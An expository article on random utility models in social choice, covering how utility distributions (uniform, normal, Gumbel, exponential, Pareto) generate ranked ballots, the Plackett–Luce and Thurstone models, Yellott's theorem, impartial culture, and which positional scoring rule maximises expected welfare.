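# Random utility models of ranked ballots, and how the distribution of utilities affects voting rules

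## What are random utilities, ranked ballots and scoring rules?

A random utility model generates ranked ballots. It gives every voter a number for every candidate, drawn at random from a probability distribution, and ranks each voter's candidates from the highest number to the lowest. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, use these models to generate artificial elections, to describe real ones, and to ask which voting rule leaves voters best off. Answering that last question requires choosing a distribution, and the choice can change the ballots voters cast, or only how much they stand to gain or lose from each result.

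### From three numbers to an election

A utility measures how much a voter values a candidate's election. Suppose a computer draws one voter's utilities at random between 0 and 1, and gets 0.62 for candidate A, 0.35 for B and 0.81 for C. The voter's ballot then ranks C first, A second and B third.

In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) write the general case as a single probability. The probability of the ballot C, A, B is the probability that X_C > X_A > X_B, where X_C is the utility drawn for C, and so on. Because each voter ranks the candidates by numerical utility, the model never produces a voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Condorcet's much older model can produce one because it settles each pair of candidates by a separate random draw.

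A ranked ballot records only the order of a voter's utilities. A voter with utilities of 0.80 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.81 for C also votes C, A, B, although this voter barely prefers C to A and much prefers either to B.

Now take ten voters. Their rankings together make up a preference profile:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
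| 1 | C | B | A |

A positional scoring rule gives fixed points for each place on a ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. Plurality rewards only first places. Borda rewards every place in equal steps: *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (2019), a simulation study of committee elections, sets the Borda score of place j among m candidates at m − j. Antiplurality gives a point for every place except the last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. On these ten ballots the three rules elect three different people:

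| Rule | Points by place | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 11 | 9 | B |
| Antiplurality | 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | C |

One common standard for the best winner is social welfare, the sum of all voters' utilities for a candidate. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) calls this sum the natural criterion for someone who knows the utilities, but notes that a voting rule has access only to the rankings.

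Suppose every voter here has utility 1 for their favourite, 0 for their last choice and x for the one in between. A's welfare is then 5, B's is 4 + 3x and C's is 1 + 7x. The ballots are the same whatever x is, but the best winner is A if x is below 1/3, B if x is between 1/3 and 3/4, and C if x is above 3/4.

Adding utilities up like this assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for every voter. Multiplying all of one voter's utilities by a hundred leaves that voter's ballot unchanged, but that voter's preferences alone may then decide which candidate has the largest sum. Most work on random utilities makes this assumption because a best winner in this sense can't be defined without it.

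### Electing a committee

Some elections fill k seats at once. A committee scoring rule gives each possible committee a score according to the places its members hold on each ballot, adds the scores over all ballots, and elects the committee with the highest total. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) writes three well-known rules in this form:

- SNTV, the single non-transferable vote, gives a committee one point for each ballot with a member in first place. It therefore elects the k candidates with the most first places.
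- k-Borda adds up the Borda scores of all the members, and so elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores.
- Chamberlin–Courant counts only the Borda score of the member whom the voter ranks highest, and treats that member as the voter's representative.

With one seat to fill, SNTV is the same as plurality, and k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant are both the same as Borda. With two seats, k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant can elect different committees. Suppose six voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and four rank them D, C, B, A. The Borda scores are 18, 16, 14 and 12, so k-Borda elects A and B. Chamberlin–Courant elects A and D, because that pair gives every voter a first choice, and SNTV also elects A and D here. The rules suit different purposes. *Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) mentions k-Borda as a way of picking the finalists of a competition, where broad approval of each finalist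 matters, and notes that the Eurovision Song Contest picks its finalists by a very similar method.

### Five distributions and their tails

The numbers in the first example came from a uniform distribution. Four others turn up regularly in work on voting.

| Distribution | Density at x | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 between 0 and 1 | flat, with a hard limit at each end |
| Normal, mean μ, standard deviation σ | exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) | symmetric bell with very thin tails |
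| Exponential, rate λ | λ·exp(−λx) for x ≥ 0 | highest at 0, then a steady decline |
| Gumbel, location θ | exp(−(x − θ))·exp(−exp(−(x − θ))) | lopsided bell, longer on the right |
| Pareto, minimum 1, tail index α | α/x^(α+1) for x ≥ 1 | highest at 1, with a heavy right tail |

The most relevant difference between the uniform, exponential, Gumbel and Pareto distributions is in the right tail, which describes how often a voter values a candidate extremely highly. This never happens under the uniform distribution, because it has a maximum. Under the exponential, the chance of exceeding x is exp(−λx), and the Gumbel's right tail also falls exponentially. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard example is the Pareto, where the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so a smaller tail index α means a heavier tail.

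A Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and an exponential distribution with rate 1/3 both have a mean of 3. They also give similar chances of a utility above 10, about 3.2% for the Pareto and 3.6% for the exponential. But the chance of a utility above 100 is one in a thousand for the Pareto and about 3 in 10^15 for the exponential. In an electorate of a thousand voters with Pareto utilities, the probability that at least one voter values a given candidate at more than 100 is roughly 63%.

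The Pareto distribution can have a tail so heavy that its mean or variance is infinite. The mean is the integral of x times the density, which equals α times the integral of x^(−α) from 1 upwards. This is finite only if α is above 1, in which case the mean is α/(α − 1). The variance requires the same integral with one more factor of x, which is finite only if α is above 2. If α is 1 or below, every candidate's expected welfare is infinite, so it can't be used to compare rules. If α is between 1 and 2, the comparison is meaningful, but a few voters with extreme utilities can change the totals substantially, so simulated averages converge slowly.

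### Order statistics

The average utility of a candidate ranked second out of five on a ballot can be calculated from order statistics, which are the values of a set of random draws sorted from lowest to highest.

The t-th lowest of m independent uniform draws on [0, 1] averages t/(m + 1). This follows from placing m + 1 independent, uniformly random points on a circle of circumference 1. Cutting the circle at one of them gives a line of length 1 with m random points on it. By symmetry, the m + 1 gaps between neighbouring points on the circle have the same average length, 1/(m + 1), and the t-th lowest point on the line lies t gaps from the start. With three candidates, a voter's utilities for their last, middle and first choices therefore average 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

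Other distributions space the utilities differently. Three draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 average 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, from lowest to highest. Three draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 2 average 1.2, 1.6 and 3.2. The middle choice's average utility is therefore halfway from the last choice's to the first choice's under the uniform, a third of the way under the exponential, and a fifth of the way under this Pareto.

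These fractions are the values of x in the ten-voter election. If all the utilities are i.i.d. (independent draws from one common distribution for every voter and candidate), B has the highest expected welfare under the uniform distribution, A has the highest under the Pareto, and the two have equal expected welfare under the exponential. The same averages give the optimal scores for a positional rule.

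### Where the idea came from

Random utility models began in psychology. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) started from the fact that people who compare the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions do not always give the same answer. He concluded that a person's inner response to each object fluctuates, and he defined his psychological scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In each comparison, the object with the higher response wins. His *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) extended the approach to complete rankings, using data from 370 people who had each ranked twenty handwriting specimens. He estimated how often one specimen beat another from the number of times each was ranked in each place, and his estimates differed from the direct count by less than one percentage point on average. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan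 Luce proposed the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Yellott's *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) recounts that Holman and Marley had shown that Thurstone's simplest model becomes equivalent to Luce's axiom if the fluctuations are independent Gumbel draws instead of normal ones.

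Economists took up the idea at about the same time. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, Block and Marschak (1959) asked which patterns of choice could come from people whose preference orders are random. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) quotes the economist Daniel McFadden's remark that Thurstone's model becomes one of economic choice when its stimuli are interpreted as levels of satisfaction. McFadden made the theory usable in the 1970s. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), he split each person's utility for an option into a part v that similar people share and a part e peculiar to the individual. If e follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i is exp(σv_i) divided by the sum of exp(σv_j) over all the options, where a larger σ means less noise.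 Repeating that choice among the candidates still unranked produces a full ballot, and this is the Plackett–Luce model. Researchers had already applied that model to political elections when Azari Soufiani and his co-authors applied the wider family of random utility models, including those with normal utilities, to combining rankings.

### Two readings of the randomness

Thurstone's work contains an ambiguity that matters for voting. His model described one observer who judges the same pair many times, and he then applied it to a group whose members each judge the pair once. He saw little problem with this, though he warned that it might fail if prejudices divided the group. But a spread of answers across a group can come from two different sources.

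On one reading of random utilities, voters have different tastes, and the only random thing is which voters are sampled. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes this as the economists' view, which was McFadden's. On this view, each individual's choice is deterministic, and the probabilities represent what the analyst does not know. On the other reading, each candidate has a quality that is the same for all voters, who perceive it with error. Azari Soufiani and colleagues set up their model this way. Each voter sees a candidate's "ground truth" utility plus some subjective noise, and the election is meant to recover the truth from the ballots.

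*Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues, 2018) fitted one model to data on both taste and perception. The taste data were 5,000 Japanese restaurant customers' rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Sea urchin had the widest spread of utilities, since people tend to love it or hate it, and tuna roll had the narrowest. For the perception data, people ranked sets of four pictures by how many dots they contained. Each picture had around 200 dots, and the differences were as small as three dots. These pictures have a correct order, so any disagreement between rankings must come from error. A random utility model with normal draws and a separate spread for each item came closest to the observed pairwise comparisons for both datasets.

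If the same formula fits both kinds of data, a researcher cannot tell from a good fit which kind they have. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) makes this point about choice data in general, where the randomness may come from one person's changing assessments or from unobserved differences between people. Mao and colleagues could separate error from taste in the dot data because they knew the number of dots. Nobody can measure a candidate's quality by counting, and a voter normally casts one ballot per election, so there are also no repeated judgments to check for wavering.

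The distinction between tastes and errors matters most for welfare when utilities are i.i.d. If the draws are tastes, one candidate will still have the highest sum of utilities, and voting rules can differ in how well they find that candidate. If the draws are errors around a common quality, all the candidates are equally good, and no rule can do better than choosing at random. Comparisons of rules by social welfare under i.i.d. utilities therefore assume that the draws are tastes. When candidates differ in their average utility and the averages are finite, the two readings agree on the best candidate in a large electorate, because the candidate with the highest average will almost surely also have the highest sum.

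A model can include both differences in voters' true utilities and noise in how they vote. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives voters different true utilities and adds Plackett–Luce noise to each voter's ballot. The noise affects only the ballots, not welfare, which is the sum of the true utilities.

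## How do utilities become ranked ballots, and when does their distribution matter?

In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) write the utility of candidate i as θ_i + Z_i. The strength θ_i is the same for every voter in a group, while the noise Z_i, which can represent taste or error, varies from voter to voter.

### Drawing a ballot

To simulate an election, a researcher does the following:

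1. Give each candidate a strength.
2. Draw a separate noise value for each candidate from the chosen distribution.
3. Add each candidate's noise to their strength.
4. Sort the candidates from the highest total to the lowest. This is one voter's ballot.
5. Keep the strengths, draw new noise, and repeat for the next voter.

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 1.10, 0.69 and 0, which are the natural logarithms of 3, 2 and 1, and the noise is Gumbel. A computer can make a Gumbel draw from a uniform draw R by calculating −ln(−ln R). If R comes out as 0.20 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.50 for C, the first voter's utilities are:

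| Candidate | Strength | Noise | Utility | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | −0.48 | 0.62 | 2nd |
| B | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.72 | 1st |
| C | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 3rd |

A is the strongest candidate, but this voter ranks B first. A voter ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one whenever the weaker candidate's noise exceeds the stronger one's by more than the difference in their strengths.

### Normal noise

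Thurstone called the simplest version of his model Case V. The noise is normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. The difference between two independent draws is then also normal, with standard deviation σ√2, so the probability that a voter ranks A above B is

P(A above B) = Φ((θ_A − θ_B)/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. If A is stronger by one standard deviation of the noise, this is Φ(0.707), or about 76%.

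Thurstone worried that the noise terms might not be independent, because an observer in a generous mood may think better of both objects. This doesn't matter if all the noise terms are equally and positively correlated. Yellott showed that such noise is equivalent to independent noise plus one shared draw that raises or lowers every candidate together. The shared draw cancels in every comparison, so feeling generous towards all the candidates doesn't change a voter's ballot. Unequal correlations do matter. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, use the name multinomial probit for the general model, in which the normal utilities can have any correlations.

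With three or more candidates, there is no simple formula for the probability of a ballot. Azari Soufiani and colleagues write it as a nested integral over all the utilities that would produce that ballot, and they knew of no closed form for normal noise. Simulating elections only requires drawing utilities and sorting them, but the usual methods for fitting the model to real ballots need the probability of each ballot. With fifty equally strong candidates, any particular ranking has a chance of about 3 in 10^65, which is too small to estimate by counting simulated ballots. *New order-statistics-based ranking models and faster computation of outcome probabilities* (Baker, 2019) gives a fast way to calculate such integrals one candidate at a time. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates instead of exponentially, and the method gave good results for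 up to 70 or 80 candidates.

### Gumbel noise gives the Plackett–Luce model

The integral can be solved exactly when the noise is Gumbel. The proof models the election as a race and uses only two facts about exponential distributions.

Let Y be an exponential draw with mean 1. Then −ln Y is a standard Gumbel draw, because −ln Y is below x exactly when Y is above e^(−x), and the chance of that is exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel's distribution function. Now define each candidate's weight as v_i = exp(θ_i). The utility of candidate i becomes

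θ_i + Z_i = ln v_i − ln Y_i = −ln(Y_i/v_i).

The ballot therefore ranks the candidates in increasing order of Y_i/v_i, with the highest-utility candidate first. This ratio follows an exponential distribution with rate v_i, so candidates with larger weights tend to rank higher.

Candidate i finishes the race first with probability v_i/V, where V is the sum of all the weights. Candidate i finishes at time t with density v_i·exp(−v_i·t), and each rival j is still running then with probability exp(−v_j·t). Multiplying i's density by all the rivals' probabilities gives v_i·exp(−V·t), which integrates to v_i/V over t from 0 to infinity.

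The second fact is that exponential waiting times have no memory. If a candidate has not finished by time t, the remaining wait has the same distribution as the wait at the start. Once somebody has won, the others are in effect starting a new race, and each comes second with a probability equal to their weight divided by the sum of the weights still running. Repeating this down the ballot gives the Plackett–Luce formula:

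P(c₁, c₂, …, c_m) = v₁/(v₁ + … + v_m) × v₂/(v₂ + … + v_m) × … × v_(m−1)/(v_(m−1) + v_m).

If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ballot A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. A voter ranks A above B with probability 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, whatever C's weight is. In terms of strengths, the probability of ranking A above B is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))), the logistic curve.

These ballots satisfy Luce's axiom. If all three candidates stand, A and B get first-place shares of 1/2 and 1/3. If C withdraws, their shares become 3/5 and 2/5, so A's share is 1.5 times B's in both cases. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that normal noise has no analogous formula and does not satisfy the axiom.

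### Yellott's theorem

Could some other noise distribution produce the same ballots? Yellott proved in 1977 that none can, under three conditions:

- Each utility is a fixed strength plus noise, and the noise terms are independent draws from one common distribution.
- The difference between two noise draws has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function over the whole real line. This means that exact ties have no chance of happening, and that upsets are always possible, however far apart two candidates are.
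- There are at least three options, and the model must agree with Luce's axiom for choices from every subset of them, whatever the strengths.

The noise must then be Gumbel, with any location and scale. The theorem is about choices of a single best option. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, extended it to ballots by proving that two such additive models give the same ranking probabilities for n options if and only if they give the same choice probabilities among them. He found this surprising, since a ranking experiment measures many more probabilities than a choice experiment. The equivalence does not hold for random utility models in general. Yellott gave an example with four options in which two models give the same probability for every choice but different probabilities for every ranking.

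The condition of at least three options is necessary because comparisons of pairs depend only on the difference between two noise draws, and several noise distributions can give the same distribution of differences. The simplest example is reversing the sign of the noise. If Z is Gumbel, then −Z is not, but the difference between two draws is logistic in both cases. Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of two independent variables can be normal only if both are, so pair comparisons alone are enough to identify normal noise. Yellott conjectured that three options would always be enough to tell two differently shaped noise distributions apart, but later found a counterexample, which does not affect the result for the Gumbel.

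The theorem does not explain why the Gumbel is special, but another of his arguments does. Imagine choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. In a random utility model, the best of the k coffees has noise equal to the largest of k draws. If one draw has distribution function F(x), the largest of k has F(x)^k. For the Gumbel this is

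exp(−k·e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln k))),

which is the same distribution moved to the right by ln k. Coffee, tea and milk all move by the same amount, so the chances stay as they were. Yellott proved that only the Gumbel has this property.

Other distributions fail in opposite directions. With uniform noise and many coffees, teas and milks, the best of each gets close to the maximum possible noise, so the strongest drink wins almost every time. Normal noise leads to the same outcome, but much more slowly. With very heavy-tailed noise, the largest draws become so big that differences in strength stop mattering, and each drink's chance of winning approaches one third.

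This argument assumes that every option is copied the same number of times. If only A is duplicated in the election with weights 3, 2 and 1, the two copies together get 6/9 of the first places, whereas A alone got 3/6. Real voters are unlikely to behave this way, because they would hardly form independent opinions of two identical candidates. The problem comes from the independence of the noise, so replacing Gumbel noise with independent normal noise would not fix it.

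### How much noise, and what kind

Multiplying all the strengths and all the noise by the same positive number changes no ballot, so the ballots depend on how large the strengths are relative to the noise. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* uses Gumbel noise with scale 1/β, which makes a candidate's weight exp(βu), where u is the voter's true utility for that candidate. If a voter's true utilities for two candidates differ by 1, the voter ranks them in the right order 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The ballots approach the voter's true order as β grows, and all orders become equally likely as β approaches 0.

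The shape of the noise matters most when candidates are far apart in strength. The following table gives the probability that the weaker of two candidates wins. Each distribution is scaled so that this probability is one quarter when the gap in strength is 1. The Cauchy distribution is a symmetric bell with tails as heavy as those of a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

| Gap in strength | Uniform | Normal | Gumbel | Cauchy |
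|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 10% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35% | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.000003% | 0.015% | 4.0% |

Uniform noise is bounded, so an upset becomes impossible once the gap is wider than the range of the noise. Yellott left such distributions out of his main definition for this reason. With Cauchy noise, doubling a large gap only about halves the chance of an upset, so even a candidate far behind the others is ranked first on some ballots.

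The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters for candidates close to each other. Suppose 60% of voters rank A above B, and two thirds rank B above C. With Gumbel noise the odds multiply (1.5 × 2 = 3), so 75% rank A above C. Normal noise gives 75.3%, uniform noise 74.7% and Cauchy noise 73.4%. A poll would need around 80,000 voters for its margin of error to be as small as the difference between the Gumbel and normal results.

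The race also connects the Gumbel and normal distributions. Baker describes a family of models, due to Henery, in which finishing times follow a gamma distribution. When the shape parameter is a whole number, each candidate finishes after that number of successive events, each with an exponential waiting time. One event gives the Plackett–Luce model, and as the number of events grows, the model approaches Thurstone's.

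If the noise distribution is lopsided, a long right tail sometimes lifts weak candidates to first place, and a long left tail sometimes drops strong candidates to last place. The same change in the noise can therefore affect plurality and antiplurality differently.

### I.i.d. utilities always give the same ballots

The shape of the utility distribution does not affect the ballots when all candidates are equally strong. The utilities are then i.i.d., so the ballots follow impartial culture, the model in which every preference order is equally likely (*Map of Elections*, 2024).

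Suppose a voter's utilities for candidates A, B and C are drawn independently from one distribution. Swapping the names of two candidates changes no probability, so the six possible orders are equally likely. If the distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero, and each order has probability exactly 1/6. With m candidates, the probability is 1/m!. This holds whether the distribution is uniform, normal, exponential or Pareto, and even if it has no finite mean.

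The voter in the first example had uniform draws of 0.62 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.81 for C. The formula (1 − R)^(−1/1.5) converts a uniform draw R into a Pareto draw with α = 1.5, so the three utilities become 1.91, 1.33 and 3.03. C's lead over A grows from 0.19 to 1.12, but the ballot is still C, A, B. A researcher can convert a whole electorate this way, from any continuous distribution to any other, without changing any ballots.

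In *Probabilistic Models of Profiles for Voting by Evaluation*, Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2024) state the result for grades between 0 and 1, using uniform, truncated normal and beta distributions as examples. The distribution must be continuous, because otherwise a voter can give two candidates the same grade. If voters grade the candidates from 0 to 6 and all seven grades are equally likely, about 39% of voters give the same grade to at least two of three candidates. Their ballots then depend on how they break ties. Breaking ties at random restores impartial culture, but listing tied candidates alphabetically does not.

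Utilities need not be independent between candidates to give impartial culture. According to *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015), it is enough that voters are independent and that the distribution treats all candidates symmetrically. It is not enough for each candidate to have the same distribution individually, so Rolland and colleagues' claim that correlated utilities still give impartial culture if every candidate's utilities are uniform is too broad. Suppose every voter feels almost exactly the same about A and B, C's utilities are independent of theirs, and all three are uniform. C then almost never comes second, and takes half of the first places while A and B get a quarter each. The claim does hold if every pair of candidates is related in the same way.

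Impartial culture also differs from *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every possible set of ballot totals is equally likely. With two voters and two candidates, there are three such sets: both voters prefer A, both prefer B, or they split. The voters therefore agree with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 under impartial culture. I.i.d. utilities never produce impartial anonymous culture, because they make voters' ballots independent, while under impartial anonymous culture one voter's ballot is evidence about another's.

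Elections under impartial culture are close. With a thousand voters and three candidates, each candidate gets about 333 first places on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, and any lead is due to chance. Real elections are rarely like this. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) calls the i.i.d. assumption the main limitation of its analysis, because some candidates are stronger than others and an American voter whose favourite is a Republican probably prefers a second Republican to a Democrat. It defends the assumption as giving clean results that often generalise well.

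### Heavy tails that leave no trace

Very different utility distributions can also produce the same ballots when candidates are of unequal strength. Any strictly increasing transformation of a voter's utilities preserves their order, so a voter who ranks by utility casts the same ballot if, for example, every utility is squared (when none is negative) or replaced by its logarithm (when all are positive). The transformation can differ from voter to voter.

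In the Plackett–Luce model, utilities with very different tails can produce identical ballots. Without the logarithm in the proof above, candidate i's utility is v_i/Y_i, which has a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution. The chance that it exceeds a large number x is approximately v_i/x, so the tail index is 1 and the mean is infinite. Its logarithm is ln v_i plus Gumbel noise, which has thin tails and a finite mean but gives the same ballots. Raising v_i/Y_i to the power 1/α produces a Fréchet distribution with tail index α and also leaves the ballots unchanged. Baker similarly observes that exponential, Weibull and Gumbel finishing times in a race can all give identical probabilities, because each can be turned into the others by stretching the time scale.

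We cannot tell from Plackett–Luce ballots alone how heavy the tails of the utilities are. Ballots that fit the model perfectly could come from voters who care mildly about the result, or from an electorate in which a few people care enormously.

Heavier tails changed the ballots in the table of upsets, but they don't in the Fréchet example. The table replaces Gumbel noise with Cauchy noise before adding it to the same strengths, and this changes which candidate ranks first. The Fréchet example transforms the finished utilities, after the noise has been added to the strengths, in a way that preserves their order. Calling a model's utilities "heavy-tailed" is therefore an incomplete description unless we also specify how the candidates differ.

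Utilities that have the form of strength plus common noise usually lose it when they are transformed. Yellott discusses when a transformation can instead give a set of independent utilities that form. The essential condition, which Michael Levine established in 1970, is that the candidates' distribution functions never cross. If they do cross, as they do when two candidates have normally distributed utilities with unequal spreads, no transformation can make the candidates differ only in strength.

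### An example in which the ballots change

Suppose the voters' utilities for A, B and C are independent exponential draws with means 3, 2 and 1. The candidate with the largest draw is ranked first, so taking the draws from smallest to largest fills the ballot from last place to first. This differs from the Plackett–Luce model with weights 3, 2 and 1, whose proof also used exponential draws but ranked the candidate with the smallest draw first.

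The rates are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and the smallest of the three draws belongs to each candidate with a probability proportional to their rate. A comes last with probability 2/11, B with probability 3/11 and C with probability 6/11. The same rule then decides which of the other two comes second. If C is last, B has the lower utility of the remaining pair with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, so the ballot A, B, C has probability 6/11 × 3/5 = 0.327. The full comparison is:

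| Ballot | Exponential utilities, means 3, 2, 1 | Plackett–Luce, weights 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| A, C, B | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| B, A, C | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| B, C, A | 0.121 | 0.083 |
| C, A, B | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| C, B, A | 0.061 | 0.067 |

Adding up the rows gives these shares:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places, exponential | 0.532 | 0.339 | 0.129 |
| First places, Plackett–Luce | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
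| Last places, exponential | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.545 |
| Last places, Plackett–Luce | 0.150 | 0.267 | 0.583 |
| Expected Borda score per voter, both models | 1.350 | 1.067 | 0.583 |

With exponential utilities, C comes first or last less often and is in the middle on 33% of ballots instead of 25%. Taking logarithms shows why. An exponential utility with mean v is v times Y, so its logarithm is ln v + ln Y, and the noise term ln Y is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed. Its long tail is on the left, so it is more likely to send a strong candidate to the bottom than to lift a weak one to the top.

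Reversing the sign does not change how often one candidate beats another, because the difference between two draws has the same distribution either way. Under both models, A beats B on 60% of ballots, A beats C on 75%, and B beats C on 67%. A candidate's Borda score on one ballot is the number of candidates ranked below them, so their expected score is the sum of their probabilities of beating each opponent. A's expected score is 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35 in both models. The pairwise probabilities don't determine first-place shares, because a candidate must beat both opponents on the same ballot to come first.

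The exponential utilities also break Luce's axiom. A gets 1.57 times as many first places as B when all three candidates stand, but 1.5 times as many without C. This follows from Yellott's theorem, since reversed Gumbel noise is not Gumbel.

Yellott came to the same pair of models by asking whether it matters if people rank from best to worst or from worst to best. If both kinds of ranking satisfy Luce's axiom, they can give each order the same probability only when all the options are equally attractive. But a computer search over all possible weights for three options found no order whose probability differed by more than 0.05, a difference he thought practically impossible to detect in an experiment. In the example above, the largest difference is 0.038.

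Small differences can still decide an election. A wins under both models in the original example, but suppose that only 73% of a large electorate votes according to one of the models, and the other 27% always ranks C, A, B. Under plurality, C then beats A by 39.2% to 36.5% with Plackett–Luce ballots, while A beats C by 38.8% to 36.4% with exponential utilities. Borda elects A in both cases, with identical expected scores. Other changes in the distribution can affect Borda, because replacing the Gumbel with the normal or the Cauchy alters the pairwise probabilities too.

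### Generating ballots and valuing them

In a study of voting rules, the distribution of utilities generates the ballots and determines how much each possible winner is worth to the voters. In the election with the loyal C voters, changing the distribution changed the ballots and therefore the plurality winner. In the ten-voter election, it changed only which candidate was best, and the same can happen with Plackett–Luce ballots.

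For example, in a large election between A and B, 60% of voters have Plackett–Luce weights of 9 for A and 1 for B, and the other 40% have weights of 1 for A and 25 for B. A gets 0.6 × 9/10 + 0.4 × 1/26, or 55.5% of the votes, and wins.

Whether A is the better winner depends on the distribution of utilities. If utilities are ln v plus Gumbel noise, A's average utility is 1.90 and B's is 1.86, so the majority has chosen correctly. If utilities are instead the square root of v/Y, they follow a Fréchet distribution with tail index 2, and averages are proportional to the square root of the weight. A's average is then 3.90 and B's is 4.61, so B is clearly better. Every voter casts the same ballot in both versions, because the second utility is an increasing function of the first, but the heavy-tailed version gives more importance to the second group's strong preference for B. No voting rule that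 uses only the ballots could elect the better candidate in both versions.

When a model separates true utility from noise, the modeler must also decide whether the noise counts as welfare. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* leaves it out, but notes that including it would make little difference in a large election if the noise has mean zero, because the errors cancel out. Cauchy noise would not cancel out, because the Cauchy distribution has no mean and the average of a million draws is as widely spread as a single draw. If such noise counts as welfare, a few voters' extreme draws can decide which candidate is best, however large the electorate is.

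When utilities are i.i.d., their distribution affects how much voters value the winner, but not how likely each ranking is. Uniform, exponential and Pareto utilities all generate impartial culture. So if one scoring rule is best for uniform utilities and another for Pareto utilities, the difference must come from how much voters value the candidates they rank first, second or last.

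## Which positional rule is best for a given distribution of utility?

*On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) proves that when utilities are i.i.d., the rule that maximises expected welfare gives each place on the ballot points equal to the average utility of the candidate ranked there.

### Why the best rule is a scoring rule

Let e_j be the average utility of a voter's j-th choice among m candidates, so that e_1 is the average of the highest of m draws and e_m the average of the lowest. Take any preference profile, and suppose that n_j voters rank candidate C in place j. The proof then has three steps:

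1. Voters' utilities are independent of each other, so only a voter's own ballot tells us anything about how much that voter values C.
2. On that ballot, only C's place matters. The draws come from one common distribution, so the order of the other candidates gives no further information about C. The voter's expected utility for C is therefore e_j.
3. Expected values add up, so C's expected welfare is n_1·e_1 + n_2·e_2 + … + n_m·e_m.

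This sum is C's total under a scoring rule with e_j points for place j. Electing the candidate with the highest total maximises expected welfare for every profile, so no rule that uses only the rankings, including runoffs and rules based on pairwise majority contests, can do better on average.

Adding the same number to every place's points, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the winner, so we can rescale the points to give first place 1 and last place 0. The rescaled points depend only on the shape of the distribution, not on its mean or spread. For example, every exponential distribution gives the same points.

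The averages are easy to calculate for three of the distributions. Under the uniform, neighbouring places are equally far apart. Under an exponential with mean 1, the average gap is 1 between first and second place, 1/2 between second and third, 1/3 between third and fourth, and so on. Under the Pareto the averages grow by multiplication instead, with e_j = e_(j+1) × j/(j − 1/α). If α is 2, a voter's first choice is worth on average twice as much as the second choice, which is worth 4/3 as much as the third. With five candidates, the best scores are:

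| Distribution | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density 2x on [0, 1] | 1 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |

The scores in the uniform row are those of the Borda count. The scores in the Pareto row are much closer to plurality, since four second places are worth only slightly more than one first place.

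### How the shape of the density sets the scores

A second theorem by Apesteguia and colleagues explains the pattern in the table. If the density of utility is flat, the best scores are equally spaced, which is the Borda rule. If the density falls as utility rises, as it does for the exponential and Pareto distributions, the gaps between scores are larger near the top of the ballot, so the best rule is closer to plurality than Borda is. If the density rises, the gaps are larger near the bottom, and the best rule is closer to antiplurality.

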